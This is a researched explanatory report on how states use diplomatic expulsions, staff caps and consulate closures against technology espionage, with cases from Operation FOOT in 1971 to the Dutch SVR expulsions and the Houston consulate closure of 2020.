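# Expelling diplomats and closing consulates in response to technology espionage

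## How a state can punish spies who have diplomatic immunity

Expulsion is the main lawful measure a government can take against a foreign spy who holds a diplomatic post. Diplomatic immunity protects accredited diplomats, including intelligence officers who pose as diplomats, from arrest and prosecution in the country where they serve (the host state). The host state can tell the government that posted them (the sending state) that they are no longer welcome, and the sending state must then take them home or end their duties. In graver cases, the host state can also make the sending state cut its embassy staff or close a consulate.

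Governments have expelled diplomats in response to election interference, attempted murder and all kinds of spying. Technology theft poses a particular problem because a stolen design keeps its value after the spy has gone home. Expulsion may therefore hurt the spying state far less than the theft helped it.

The weights of AI models, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, are now worth stealing. Training a leading model takes a great deal of computing power, data and skilled work, but a thief who copies the files containing its weights can run the model without training it, given enough suitable chips. A state might want to do this to save money and time, or to get a model that its developer keeps from foreign customers. It could also retrain the copy to remove the safeguards that make the model refuse dangerous requests, or search it for weaknesses that the original shares. The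 stolen copy becomes less useful as the developer builds newer models.

### Embassies and the 1961 Convention

The Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations sets the basic rules. Eighty-one states attended the 1961 conference that negotiated it, according to Denza's note for the United Nations, *Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations*. Almost every state has since joined the convention. The full text is in the Centre for International Law's *1961 Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations* (1961).

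Article 29 bars the host from arresting or detaining a diplomat, and Article 31 exempts diplomats from its criminal courts and from testifying. Article 37 extends the criminal immunity to administrative and technical staff, including spies posted as technicians. Article 22 bars the police from entering the embassy without the consent of its head, so the host cannot lawfully recover a stolen document from inside the building without that consent. Article 27 also bars the police from opening the diplomatic bag, the sealed consignment in which an embassy sends papers home.

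Only the sending state can waive the immunity, and it must do so expressly (Article 32). Riehle (2023), a former US counterintelligence analyst, notes in *Soviet and Russian Diplomatic Expulsions* that governments have occasionally agreed to a waiver for an extreme crime such as vehicular homicide, but never for espionage, where the officer was doing what his government sent him to do. For the same reason, it helps the host very little that Article 31 leaves him subject to the courts of his own country.

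Diplomatic immunity does not make spying lawful. Article 41 of the Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations requires everyone with immunity to respect the host state's laws, and it bars any use of the embassy that is incompatible with its functions. Under Article 3, those functions include finding out about conditions in the host country "by all lawful means". A diplomat who asks an engineer questions over lunch may be lawfully gathering information or may be recruiting the engineer, and the host state will often struggle to prove which.

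Article 9 of the Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations lets a host state remove embassy staff it cannot prosecute. The host may notify the sending state "at any time and without having to explain its decision" that a diplomat is *persona non grata* (unwelcome), or that a member of the non-diplomatic staff is "not acceptable". The sending state must then recall the person or end their functions at the embassy. If it does neither within a reasonable period, the host may stop recognising the person as a member of the mission, and they then lose their protection. *Persona non grata declarations under international diplomatic law* (2024) argues that international law puts few constraints on a host that uses this power.

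When the United States sued Iran over the seizure of the US embassy in Tehran, Iran had complained of American espionage run from the building. The International Court of Justice held that even proven espionage would not have excused the seizure, because diplomatic law already provided a remedy that Iran had not used (ICJ 1980). Police may briefly arrest a diplomat to stop a crime in progress, but the lasting remedy is to send him home. The court called this remedy "entirely efficacious", since a diplomat who is about to lose his immunity will leave in his own interest. The court was right that this gets him out of the country, but it was not considering whether his departure repairs the harm, which it does not when a blueprint has been copied.

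If the two states have not agreed on the size of the embassy, Article 11 also lets the host limit it to what the host considers "reasonable and normal". The host may refuse officials of a particular category too, provided that it treats all states alike.

### Consulates and the 1963 Convention

Consulates, the offices outside the embassy that issue visas and look after citizens and trade, have weaker protections under a separate treaty, the 1963 Vienna Convention on Consular Relations (text on Refworld). Under Article 4, a consulate may open only with the host's consent, and the host must also approve its location and district. The convention sets out no procedure for ordering a consulate to close, but Article 27 covers the care of the building after a "temporary or permanent closure", and a consulate would be hard to keep open once the host withdrew its consent.

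Consular officers have narrower immunity than diplomats. Under the Vienna Convention on Consular Relations, they are immune from the host's courts only for acts "performed in the exercise of consular functions" (Article 43), and the host may detain them before trial for a grave crime if a competent judicial authority decides to (Article 41). Gathering scientific and commercial information counts as a consular function only when the means are lawful, so a consul who buys trade secrets has much weaker legal protection than an embassy diplomat who does the same. In principle the host could prosecute him. It can also expel him under Article 23 without giving reasons, which is quicker and exposes less of the evidence.

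### The measures, from mildest to most severe

1. The host summons the ambassador and protests. Nobody has to leave. Governments often combine the protest with something harsher: in May 2025, according to The Diplomatic Insight's *Persona Non Grata*, Pakistan called in India's chargé d'affaires, the diplomat then in charge of the mission, and gave one of its staff 24 hours to go.
2. The host demands a quiet recall. The officer leaves and neither side announces it. Secrecy protects the investigation that caught him and makes retaliation less likely. Riehle cites a State Department list of 94 Soviet officials whom the United States expelled between 1946 and 1983; 24 of those removals had never become public.
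3. The host publicly expels the officers it has caught. The usual formula is "activities incompatible with diplomatic status". Riehle finds that espionage cases typically cost the sending state one or two people each.
4. The host expels officials who had no part in the operation. Article 9 permits this because it requires no reason. Lawyers call it retorsion, an unfriendly but lawful answer to another state's conduct, and GPIL's *Persona non grata declarations as general act of retorsion* treats the expulsion of a diplomat as the classic example. Many of the countries that removed Russian officials in 2018, after a poisoning in England, did so on this footing.
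5. The host caps the staff. An expelled officer leaves a vacancy that the sending state may fill, whereas a cap abolishes the post. In 1972 a new Bolivian government made the Soviet Union withdraw 119 officials from La Paz, which left fewer than ten.
6. The host closes a consulate. Everyone who worked there loses the base, whether or not the host suspected them. Iran shut the Soviet consulate in Isfahan in 1980, and the United States shut China's consulate in Houston in 2020.
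7. The host breaks off diplomatic relations. The ICJ described this as the "more radical remedy" for abuses that reach serious proportions. Britain used it against Libya in 1984, after a shot from the Libyan mission in London killed a policewoman. Even then, Denza records, everyone inside the mission left England under the protection of immunity.

These steps are only roughly in order of severity, and governments skip some of them. A deep staff cut, for example, can hurt more than the loss of a minor consulate.

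### Official cover, non-official cover and reciprocity

These measures work only against people who are in the country officially. Official cover is the practice of posting an intelligence officer abroad as a diplomat, consular officer or trade official. Such an officer has immunity (if his post carries it), an inviolable office and secure communications home. But the host state knows his name, because the sending state must notify it of every appointment, and can have him followed.

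An officer under non-official cover might work as a business traveller or a student, and has no diplomatic post or immunity. The host country finds such officers harder to spot but can imprison those it catches. It can also imprison the local people whom either kind of officer recruits. Riehle describes a Russian military attaché, Eduard Shishmakov, who apparently worked under both kinds of cover. Poland expelled him in 2014 for trying to recruit Polish officials. Polish officials later recognised him under another surname, and without diplomatic cover, in connection with an attempted coup in Montenegro. He disappeared before anyone arrested him.

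The operators behind remote intrusion, the theft of data over computer networks, can work from abroad, which leaves the victim state with no culprit to expel. It can still expel other officials of the same foreign state, but that is retorsion, and the people expelled have a looser connection to the offence.

Whoever the host expels, it should expect to lose diplomats of its own. Denza observes that a state's representatives abroad are "in a sense hostages" to its conduct at home. Article 47 of the 1961 Convention bans discrimination between states, but it lets a host apply a rule restrictively to a state that has done the same to it. The other side usually responds with reciprocal expulsion, removing a similar number of the host's diplomats. When Washington expelled twelve Russians from Moscow's UN mission in February 2022, Moscow expelled twelve Americans a day after the announcement. Robert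 Downes, a retired US diplomat, recounts this in the Washington International Diplomatic Academy's *Diplomatic Chess or Checkers* and thinks Washington had probably delayed the expulsions partly to keep its own people in Russia longer.

A state that retaliates need not expel the same number of diplomats, or diplomats of the same rank. When Venezuela expelled a US naval officer in 2006, the United States expelled someone more senior, the chief of staff to the Venezuelan ambassador. Downes recalls that this seemed to quiet the Venezuelan government for a while. Retaliation is also not always automatic. In a 1984 assessment quoted by Riehle, the State Department concluded that the Soviet Union was less likely to retaliate when the American evidence was hard and the case stayed out of the press.

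The risk of reciprocal expulsions gives governments a reason to leave known spies in place. In 1985, a defector whom the Danish security service had helped to run reached Britain, and the service recommended expelling eleven KGB officers from Copenhagen. The government refused. Its justice minister argued that it was wiser to watch and obstruct officers Denmark could identify than to start again with unknown replacements.

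### What expulsion is for, and how to count its cost

Governments expel spies to disrupt a network, to signal displeasure, and to deter the next operation by penalizing this one, though they seldom separate these purposes in public. Expulsion disrupts a network because the officer can no longer meet his sources and his replacement needs time to settle in. DW's *What is a persona non grata?* describes the measure as mostly a symbolic gesture of displeasure. NATO combined all three purposes after the poisoning in 2018, when it cut the permanent size of Russia's mission to the alliance from 30 people to 20. Its secretary general, Jens Stoltenberg, said the cut sent a message that Russia's actions had consequences and would reduce Russia's capacity to spy on the alliance (Peace Palace Library, 2018).

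Evidence is uneven on whether expulsions send a signal, disrupt spying and deter it. Anyone can see a signal, and a host state can often tell when a spy network has gone quiet, but deterrence is hard to observe because it would consist of operations that were never launched. Riehle divides the threat from a spy service into intent, capability and opportunity, and finds that expulsions temporarily reduced the Soviet Union's opportunities but barely changed its intent.

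The spying state's relations with the host may suffer, which can affect trade, visas or negotiations unrelated to espionage. Its intelligence service may also lose experienced officers, contact with agents and posts it can use as cover. The damage to the service is sometimes smaller than it looks, because expelled officers can be sent elsewhere. At least seventeen Soviet officers turned up in a new country after being expelled from another, and one of them, Dmitriy Dyakonov, was expelled from Argentina, Brazil and Mexico in turn.

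To compare such losses with the value of what a spy steals, one has to allow for the thefts that go unpunished. The expected cost of expulsion to a state that is considering a theft is

expected cost = (chance that the host discovers and attributes the theft) × (chance that expulsion follows) × (loss when it does).

Attribution means establishing which state was behind an operation and being willing to say so. The chance of expulsion applies only to attributed thefts, and the loss from an expulsion includes damage to relations and to the spying state's intelligence service. In an invented example, the host catches and attributes 40% of thefts and expels someone in a quarter of those cases, and each expulsion costs the spying state the equivalent of $50 million. The expected cost of a theft is then 0.4 × 0.25 × $50 million, or $5 million. A theft worth $20 million is therefore worthwhile on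 average, even though an expulsion costs more than the theft brings in.

Because the three terms multiply, a low value for any one of them lowers the whole product. For example, a harsher penalty has little effect if the host rarely catches anyone. The terms also affect one another. A host with many of its own officers in the other capital has more to lose from retaliation, so it may be slower to expel. The formula leaves out other penalties that a spying state would also take into account, such as sanctions or the trial of a recruited employee.

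Public records can understate the number of expulsions. About a quarter of those on the State Department's list were not publicly announced.

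## Technology thefts that led to expulsions, and thefts that did not

Governments have expelled officials over stolen technology many times, nearly always after catching someone who worked from an embassy, consulate or trade office. When a foreign state's hackers stole data from abroad, the victim's government usually responded with criminal charges, sanctions or public blame instead of expelling diplomats.

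### The Dutch case of 2020

On 9 December 2020 the Dutch foreign ministry summoned the Russian ambassador and told him that two of his diplomats were *persona non grata*. Both worked for the SVR, Russia's civilian foreign intelligence service. The interior minister, Kajsa Ollongren, explained the decision the next day in a letter to parliament, which blog.cyberwar.nl (2020) translated into English. The Dutch security service also published an account, AIVD (2020).

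One of the two officers had built what the AIVD called a substantial network of sources, all of whom worked or had worked in the Dutch high-tech sector. He paid some of them. He wanted information on artificial intelligence, semiconductors and nanotechnology, which the AIVD said have uses in both weapons and civilian products. The second officer supported him. The AIVD's director, Erik Akerboom, reportedly said there was fairly intensive contact in at least ten cases, and the service released video of one meeting.

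Nobody has said publicly what the sources handed over. The AIVD thought it "very likely" that the spying had harmed the organisations where the sources worked, but it did not quantify the harm.

The AIVD then confronted the sources to end the contact. It sent official reports to several companies and one institution of higher education so that they could take their own measures. It also sent a report to the immigration service, which, according to the newspaper NRC, used it to act against one source under immigration law. The government named none of the people or firms and announced no prosecutions, so in 2020 the two officers, despite their immunity, faced a more visible penalty than most of their sources. Under Dutch law at the time, working covertly for a foreign intelligence service was not in itself a crime, so a prosecutor would have had to show that a source had given away a state,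 official or trade secret. The government promised to close this gap, and a wider espionage law took effect in May 2025.

Moscow called the expulsions a provocation. On 18 January 2021 it summoned the acting head of the Dutch embassy, Joost Reijntjes, and expelled two Dutch diplomats citing the principle of reciprocity, according to DutchNews.nl's *Russia expels two Dutch diplomats in retaliatory move* (2021).

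The 2020 expulsions closed one network, but other Russian spies remained at the embassy. In March 2022, after the invasion of Ukraine, the Dutch government expelled another 17 Russian intelligence officers who had diplomatic posts. A month later, an officer of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, tried to enter the country under a Brazilian identity to start an internship at the International Criminal Court. The Dutch authorities refused him entry and put him on the first flight back to Brazil (AIVD, 2022). His case does not show how Russia responded to the 2020 expulsions, because he belonged to a different service and had a different target, and a false identity of that kind takes years to build.

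### Operation FOOT, 1971

Britain's removal of 105 Soviet officials in September 1971, code-named FOOT, was far larger, and technology was only one of its causes.

Britain had already tried milder measures. After an RAF technician was convicted of spying in 1968, the government capped the staff of the Soviet embassy. The Soviet Union responded by employing diplomats' wives and placing more people, including intelligence officers, in other offices such as its trade delegation. By 1971 it had about 550 staff in Britain, according to the Military Intelligence Museum's *1971 Operation Foot*. Expelling officers one at a time had not worked either. George Walden, then on the Soviet desk at the Foreign Office, recalled that Moscow would expel a Briton in return and send another KGB officer to London. The Soviet Union had about five times as many people in London as Britain had in Moscow, so Britain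 ran short of staff first. Walden also learned that MI5, the domestic security service, needed nine people to follow one Soviet officer. His account comes from Hollingsworth's *Espionage In The UK*, which draws on Walden's memoirs and on other officials of the time.

Several of those officials thought technology was a main object of the spying. On 25 May 1971 the head of MI5 told senior civil servants that at least thirty to forty Soviet officers in Britain were running agents in government or industry. The head of MI6, the foreign intelligence service, added that the KGB gave high priority to scientific and technical secrets, and to commercial information with military uses. In July the foreign and home secretaries sent the prime minister, Edward Heath, a memorandum on the proposed expulsion. They estimated that at least 120 Soviet intelligence officers, possibly 200, were in Britain, and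 they listed Concorde, the British-French supersonic airliner, among the targets. Sir John Killick, ambassador in Moscow after FOOT, later said much of the spying was "to get technology, no question about it".

The government gave Moscow several chances to withdraw its officers quietly. The foreign secretary, Sir Alec Douglas-Home, raised the matter with his Soviet counterpart, Andrei Gromyko, in October 1970, and Gromyko told him "the Soviet Union has no spies". Douglas-Home wrote to him afterwards and again in August 1971, but received no reply. Ministers meanwhile held back because they did not want to upset negotiations over Berlin.

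Two events then led the British government to act sooner. Oleg Lyalin, a KGB officer in the trade delegation who had been secretly helping MI5 since the spring, defected after police arrested him for drunk driving at the end of August. A few days later the wartime allies signed the Berlin agreement. On 24 September the Foreign Office gave the Soviet chargé d'affaires a list of 90 people who had to leave within two weeks and another of 15 who were abroad and could not return. It also barred any increase in the number of Soviet diplomats and warned that reprisals would lead to more expulsions.

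A Reuters newsreel of the departures from London's docks described the 105 as accused of industrial espionage and extensive spying. But Lyalin's job was to plan wartime sabotage, and *‘Giving the Russians a Bloody Nose’ (2006)*, a study based on the British archives, finds that resentment at Soviet abuse of diplomatic privileges also lay behind the decision. FOOT is therefore weak evidence of how strongly Britain would have responded to industrial spying alone. A few of the 105 were genuine diplomats rather than spies, a mistake the Foreign Office accepted in order to expel so many people.

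The Soviet reply was small. Moscow expelled four British embassy staff and a businessman, and barred ten people who had served there before. A *Guardian* headline put the total at 18, presumably by counting more of those barred. Although two of the four diplomats were the last staff of the embassy section that studied Soviet internal affairs, foreign observers in Moscow thought the Kremlin had done the least it could to save face, according to NZPA-Reuter's *‘Face-Saving’ Expulsions*. British officials had also feared that trade with the Soviet Union would suffer, but it hardly did.

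FOOT did far more damage to Soviet intelligence than the Dutch expulsions of 2020 did. Britain gave its allies the names of the expelled officers, and the allies refused them visas when they sought new postings. Andrew, MI5's authorised historian, writes in *The later Cold War* that most Soviet agents in Britain stopped work for several years and that the KGB had to ask Cuba and its East European allies for help. Geoffrey Prime, who Andrew thinks was probably the KGB's most important agent in Britain, kept spying. Prime worked at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. The KGB had recruited him in Berlin and met him only outside Britain, so he did not depend on anyone in London.

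The KGB partly recovered by recruiting ordinary embassy staff, and leaked files list nineteen members of the embassy as its agents by 1973. Andrew judges that its main achievements during this recovery were in scientific and technological espionage. This kind of spying seems to have recovered best, perhaps because companies were easier to approach than ministries. The KGB also kept what it had already collected. One source on Concorde, code-named Agent Ace, gave the Soviets 90,000 pages, according to an article carried by the Belfer Center.

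### Smaller expulsions over technology

Most expulsions over technology involved one or two people. The table lists some of the technology cases in the US State Department's *Expulsions of Soviet Officials Worldwide, 1986* (1987), which covers 1970 to 1986 and compiles public reports, many of them from newspapers.

| Date | Host state | What the officials wanted | Cover and method | Who left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
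| October 1976 | France | Plans for a secret jet engine | Commercial officer, in a wig and dark glasses, collected a dossier at a church | One official |
| March–April 1978 | Netherlands | Data on the F-16 fighter and military electronics | Trade mission, tourist office and jointly owned companies | Four people, with a fifth barred from returning |
| February 1982 | Norway | F-16 data and embargoed American products | Trade officials tried to bribe subcontractors and set up front companies | Two officials |
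| June 1983 | Japan | Computer technology | First secretary offered a computer executive money to start a consulting firm as a front | One official, with a second reported on the same flight |
| May 1984 | Denmark | Embargoed electronics and computers | Engineers in the embassy's commercial section tried to buy them | Two officials |
| July 1986 | Switzerland | Computer technology and university research | Embassy official | One official |
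| August 1986 | United States | Robotics, computers and artificial intelligence | UN official paid an informant who was working with the FBI | One official, after his arrest |

Trade offices and jointly owned companies recur in these cases. They gave Soviet officers an ordinary reason to talk to engineers and salesmen, but did not always give them immunity. In the American case, Gennadiy Zakharov was a KGB officer employed by the UN Secretariat, a job that carried no diplomatic immunity, so the FBI could arrest him on a subway platform. He still went home about five weeks later, in a settlement that also freed an American journalist whom Moscow had arrested.

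The State Department's list contains no Soviet response to any of the cases in the table, though there may have been responses that nobody reported. Some of its entries suggest that the spying continued after expulsions. In February 1983 Italy removed the deputy director of the Soviet airline Aeroflot in Rome, who had been about to collect microfilmed plans of the Tornado, a European combat aircraft. In January 1986 Italy expelled Aeroflot's station manager at Rome airport and an embassy official, and press reports suggested that they too had been after the Tornado. Sweden expelled Soviet officials over electronics and industrial secrets in 1982, 1983 and 1986.

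Other governments removed larger groups when an insider gave them names. France expelled 47 Soviet officials in 1983 based on documents from a KGB officer. In 1988 a GRU officer working at a UN agency in Montreal defected, and his information led Canada to the officers handling agents inside a defence contractor. Riehle recounts that Canada expelled eight officials and barred nine former ones, then removed two more when Moscow retaliated.

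In August 2020, a few months before the Dutch case, Norway's security service arrested an employee of DNV GL, a firm that certifies ships and industrial equipment, after he met a Russian intelligence officer in an Oslo restaurant. Norway expelled the officer, who had a post at the Russian trade delegation, and Moscow expelled one Norwegian diplomat. Austria expelled a Russian diplomat in the same month. Its foreign ministry would say only that he had broken the Vienna Convention, but Austrian newspapers linked him to industrial spying on a technology company. Russia expelled one Austrian diplomat in return.

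In a similar case, Japan made no public declaration against the official involved. In January 2020 its police arrested a former employee of the telecommunications company SoftBank, suspected of passing company data to a Russian trade official. The police asked for the official to come in for questioning. He flew home in February.

### Thefts by remote intrusion

In May 2014 the US Justice Department charged five officers of Unit 61398, a hacking unit of the Chinese army, with breaking into American companies and a trade union. According to the indictment, the hackers took designs for pipes from Westinghouse, which was building nuclear power plants in China, and cost and production data from the solar manufacturer SolarWorld. China denied the charges and suspended its participation in a joint working group on cyber issues. The five officers have never stood trial, and neither government publicly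 expelled anyone over the case.

The breach of the US Office of Personnel Management, disclosed in 2015, exposed records on about 22 million people, including background checks of applicants for security clearances. James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, called China the leading suspect, but the Obama administration made no formal accusation and announced no expulsion. American officials regarded the breach as spying they would have done themselves given the chance, which made it awkward to punish. Because the stolen material was government records and not technology, the case is weak evidence of how Washington responds when a company's designs are stolen.

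In September 2015 Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed that neither government would carry out or knowingly support the hacking of trade secrets for commercial gain. The threat of sanctions helped produce the agreement, and expulsions played no part. The security company FireEye reported in 2016 that intrusions by Chinese groups had dropped sharply, but it dated the start of the fall to the middle of 2014, more than a year before the agreement. The indictment of Unit 61398 and Xi's reorganisation of the Chinese army may have contributed. The improvement did not last, and in December 2018 the Justice Department charged two more Chinese hackers over a campaign that it alleged had continued into that year.

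Two months earlier it had announced charges against ten people over the theft of jet engine technology. The accused included a group of hackers, two employees of a French aerospace company, and two officers of the Jiangsu branch of the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence service. Prosecutors alleged that one employee had planted malicious software for the officers and that the other had warned them when investigators found it. This operation did use human sources, but they worked at the company's office in Suzhou, China. Their handlers did not need an embassy in France or the United States, so there were again no diplomats to expel.

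Xu Yanjun, another officer of the same Jiangsu branch, did travel abroad. He was seeking engine technology from GE Aviation and went from China to Belgium in April 2018 to meet one of its engineers. Belgian police arrested him there at the request of the United States. Xu had no diplomatic post, and Belgium extradited him. In 2022 an American court sentenced him to 20 years in prison, a far heavier penalty than any diplomat in this section received.

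The most recent case is a set of intrusions into American telecommunications companies, which investigators attribute to a Chinese group that Microsoft named Salt Typhoon. The US government confirmed the intrusions in the autumn of 2024. The hackers took customers' call records, listened to the communications of a small number of people in government and politics, and copied information about court-ordered wiretaps. In January 2025 the US Treasury sanctioned a company in Sichuan that it accused of taking part. That August the United States and a dozen allies issued a joint technical warning that named three Chinese companies. No government has publicly announced the expulsion of a Chinese diplomat over the intrusions.

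### How well the pattern holds

The record suggests that a host state tends to expel when an accredited officer ran the source on its territory, and seldom does so when the thief stayed abroad. The thief's presence in the country seems to matter more than the method. In 2018, for example, four GRU officers travelled to The Hague and tried to hack into the wi-fi of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons from the car park of a hotel next door. The Dutch authorities sent them out of the country immediately, according to DutchNews.nl.

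This comparison has a serious weakness, however, because the officials expelled in the cases above were all Soviet or Russian, while the four remote thefts were all attributed to China. Western governments may be more willing to expel Russians because they trade much less with Russia. Separating the two explanations would require cases of Russian theft by remote intrusion and of Chinese operations run by accredited officers.

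Both the thief's location and the state behind him appear to affect whether a theft leads to expulsions, but there are too few cases to say which matters more. When the United States expelled ten Russian officials in 2021, the intrusion through SolarWinds software was one of its stated reasons, so remote hacking can lead to expulsions if the relationship is already bad enough. In the autumn of 2019 the United States expelled two Chinese embassy officials who had driven onto a military base in Virginia, so Washington will expel Chinese diplomats whom it catches in person. The closing of China's consulate in Houston in 2020 is harder to classify because Washington justified it with a broad complaint about the theft of intellectual property.

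Governments do not always expel the accredited officers they catch, as Denmark's refusal in 1985 showed. In 1971 a GRU defector identified 37 intelligence officers in the Soviet embassy in Brussels, and Belgium expelled nine of them. Riehle adds that the Belgian government had meant to keep the expulsions quiet, but someone leaked them.

### Removals that nobody announced

Such secrecy distorts any count, and the State Department warned that its own worldwide totals were too low. In December 1970 a British member of parliament asked how many Soviet-bloc officials the government had expelled for spying in the previous five years. According to Hansard (1970), the minister answered that it "would not be in the public interest" to give the details. The 2019 expulsion of the two Chinese officials became known only because *The New York Times* reported it months later.

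Keeping an expulsion secret does not always prevent retaliation. Time reported in the 1950s that the State Department had secretly expelled three Soviet diplomats and that Moscow had expelled two Americans anyway. Some technology cases were also kept quiet. The Los Angeles Times (1986) reported that three Soviet officials had been "quietly sent home" in April 1983 after trying to obtain secret American technology, and that Moscow expelled an American diplomat two months later without giving specific charges. The three officials are probably the men named under April 1983 in the State Department's list. If so, their expulsion did not stay secret for long, though others may have.

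"No expulsion followed" can therefore mean only that no government announced one and no journalist found out about one. A few officials may have gone home quietly after one of the Chinese intrusions.

The record is also distorted in the other direction, making expulsion look like a more common response than it is. Spying by embassy officers often becomes public because of an expulsion, while cases that ended with a private warning, or with the officer left in place under surveillance, mostly stay secret. A Swedish newspaper quoted in the State Department's list reported that Soviet intelligence officers had made about 15 attempts to recruit people in Sweden in 1981, but the list has no Swedish expulsions for that year.

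## The closing of China's consulate in Houston in 2020

On Tuesday 21 July 2020 the Trump administration ordered China to close its consulate in Houston, saying it wanted to protect American intellectual property. This was the first time the United States had closed a Chinese consulate since the two countries opened relations in 1979, and it is the harshest diplomatic measure that Washington has publicly tied to Chinese technology theft. But officials did not identify any design that had passed through the building or accuse any staff member by name of stealing one.

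### From the order to the closure

On the same Tuesday the Justice Department unsealed an indictment of two Chinese hackers, Li Xiaoyu and Dong Jiazhi. According to the department's *Two Chinese Hackers Working with the Ministry of State Security Charged*, the pair had spent more than ten years breaking into the networks of hundreds of companies and other organisations. Prosecutors alleged that they worked sometimes for their own profit and sometimes for the Ministry of State Security, and that they had recently looked for weaknesses in the networks of companies developing Covid-19 vaccines, tests and treatments. Both men lived in China and hacked from there.

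Beijing said the consulate had 72 hours to close (Yiu, 2020). That evening its staff burned papers in open metal barrels in the courtyard. Police and firefighters answered a call about the smoke but did not enter, because the building had consular protection.

The news became public on Wednesday. Stephen Biegun, the deputy secretary of state, told a Senate committee that the United States had withdrawn its consent for the consulate to operate, which is the legal way to close one under consular law. China's foreign ministry called the order illegal and an "unprecedented escalation". Donald Trump said it was "always possible" that he would close more Chinese missions. In a speech in California on Thursday, his secretary of state, Mike Pompeo, called on "free nations" to triumph over a "new tyranny" in China.

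On Friday 24 July Beijing ordered the United States to close its consulate in Chengdu, in south-western China, also within 72 hours. In Houston, vans with diplomatic plates drove away as the 4 p.m. deadline arrived, the Associated Press reported. A locksmith then forced a door and State Department officials went in.

### What officials alleged and what they made public

Officials made their case mostly in interviews and background briefings, and they added accusations during the week. David Stilwell, who ran East Asian policy at the State Department, told The New York Times that Houston was the epicentre of research theft in the United States (*U.S. Orders China to Close Houston Consulate*, 2020). The newspaper also obtained a seven-page document in which law enforcement officials outlined several FBI investigations linked to the consulate. The State Department said Chinese agents had tried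 to steal data from the Texas A&M medical system and the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2020).

Three unnamed officials told the press on the Friday that what had happened at Houston was the "tip of the iceberg", and one said the FBI had about 2,000 active Chinese counterintelligence cases (Bloomberg, *Years of Chinese Espionage Prompted Consulate Closing, U.S. Says*, 2020). *Trump administration shuttered Chinese consulate in Houston* (Turner, 2020) adds a motive for the closure that the State Department had not mentioned. Intelligence sources told Turner that Chinese officials based mostly in Houston had been threatening American energy firms over their work in the South China Sea.

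| Allegation | What was public at the time | Source |
|---|---|---|
| False travel documents | A date (31 May), an airport, and the name of the consul general, Cai Wei, who was said to have escorted travellers to a charter flight with two colleagues | The New York Times |
| Recruiting researchers for Chinese talent programmes | A figure of more than 50 researchers and academics in the area, without names | The New York Times |
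| Pressing people wanted by Beijing to return to China | A broad outline of FBI investigations | The New York Times |
| Theft of trade secrets | Two convictions in the region, which officials did not publicly trace to the consulate | Bloomberg |
| Theft of medical research, including work on vaccines | The names of two Texas medical institutions, and nothing to support the claim about vaccines | The Philadelphia Inquirer |
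| Visa fraud by researchers with military ties | Charges against individuals, one of whom had taken shelter in the San Francisco consulate | Bloomberg |
| Pressure on American energy firms | Statements by unnamed intelligence sources | Turner |

Unlike the most specific allegation, which concerned false documents, the trade secret convictions involved technology. Shan Shi, a scientist in Texas, conspired to steal the method for making syntactic foam, a buoyant material used in submarines and deep-water drilling, and received 16 months in prison. Hongjin Tan stole trade secrets from his employer, an Oklahoma petroleum company, and received two years. Both men had applied to the Thousand Talents programme, through which China recruits scientists working abroad, and officials said that the Houston consulate promoted it. This links the consulate to the thefts only weakly, since people can apply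 to the programme without a consul's help. The Intercept found an FBI bulletin on Shi's case, written five months before the closure, that did not mention the consulate.

The medical cases were even weaker. The FBI had spent 17 months investigating scientists at MD Anderson, and the hospital gave it access to the accounts of 23 employees. Some researchers resigned, retired or lost their jobs, but prosecutors charged nobody with economic espionage or the theft of intellectual property. According to The Intercept, most of what investigators found in cases of this kind was grant fraud or undeclared links to Chinese institutions.

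In The Washington Free Beacon's *Chinese Officials at Houston Consulate Engaged in Espionage and Cyber Theft*, a senior Justice Department official said that prosecuting the people who ran the operations was unlikely because of diplomatic immunity and other factors. Immunity can only partly explain the lack of trials, because consular officers have a narrower form of it than embassy diplomats. It also cannot explain why Washington did not simply expel the culprits. Mark Cohen, an American law professor, observed on his blog, China IPR, that the hackers' indictment mentioned nobody at the consulate. If investigators had identified a consular official, he wrote, the usual course would have been to declare that person *persona non grata*.

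### The doubts, and the Justice Department's reply

Daniel Russel, who held Stilwell's job under Barack Obama, said the Houston consulate had no particular reputation for espionage during his time at the State Department and the National Security Council. He said he could not see what China could do there that it could not do from its other posts or through non-official cover. His remarks appear in *US move to shut China's Houston consulate draws questions about political motives*, a CNN report carried by WRAL. Jeff Moon, a former trade official, told CNN that a government worried about intellectual property would have closed the San Francisco consulate, which covers Silicon Valley. Senator Angus King, who sat on the intelligence committee, knew of no recent intelligence that might have prompted the order.

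People in Houston who knew the local research cases were baffled too. Gordon Quan, an immigration lawyer who had helped arrange talks between the FBI's field office and the Asian American community, called the accusations "more smoke than fire". American prosecutors had brought hundreds of cases related to economic espionage in the preceding years, but only a few were connected to Texas.

Two former intelligence officials gave a more mixed account in Axios' *How the U.S.-China consulate closures could impact espionage* (2020). One said that Houston had been "the lowest priority of all the consulates" for American counterintelligence. The other said it was "not a hotbed" but had enough intelligence activity to notice, including an officer's recent "blatant handling" of a source inside a large American company. This is the closest publicly known case to a technology theft run from the consulate,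 though nobody has said what the source supplied or whether it was technology. If it happened as described, it resembles the Dutch case of 2020, and the standard response would have been to expel the officer.

John Demers, who headed the Justice Department's National Security Division, said the closure was unrelated to the indictment of the hackers in China. He said it followed "a slow buildup" rather than any single incident, and that the government wanted to disrupt Chinese espionage as well as object to it. He also told The New York Times that the administration had not chosen Houston at random.

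Demers's reply explains why no culprit was identified. A government that wants to remove a base does not need to prove who did what, and expelling officers one at a time lets the other side replace them, as Britain found before 1971. His reply does not explain why the administration chose Houston over San Francisco, and he gave no details that would. In The Heritage Foundation's *Closure of China's Consulate in Houston Signals Continuing Decline in U.S.-China Relations* (2020), Dean Cheng thought the closure would probably disrupt any espionage run from the building and might well be worth the damage to relations, but he urged the administration to say why it had picked this consulate.

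Few sceptics denied that China had used the Houston consulate for spying, and one serving intelligence official told CNN that "of course" it had. The sceptics doubted that Houston was exceptional, and nothing that officials published showed that it was. These doubts are hard to settle because officials may have held evidence that they could not publish without exposing informants or surveillance.

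### Why July 2020

In the months before the closure, the administration had restricted the travel of Chinese diplomats, made several Chinese state news organisations register as diplomatic entities, and barred graduate students and researchers with ties to Chinese military institutions. It had also imposed sanctions over Xinjiang and Hong Kong, as GZERO Media's *Houston, we have a problem (with China)* noted. China complained, among other things, that American officials had opened its diplomatic mail in October and June, according to an NPR report carried by KUAF.

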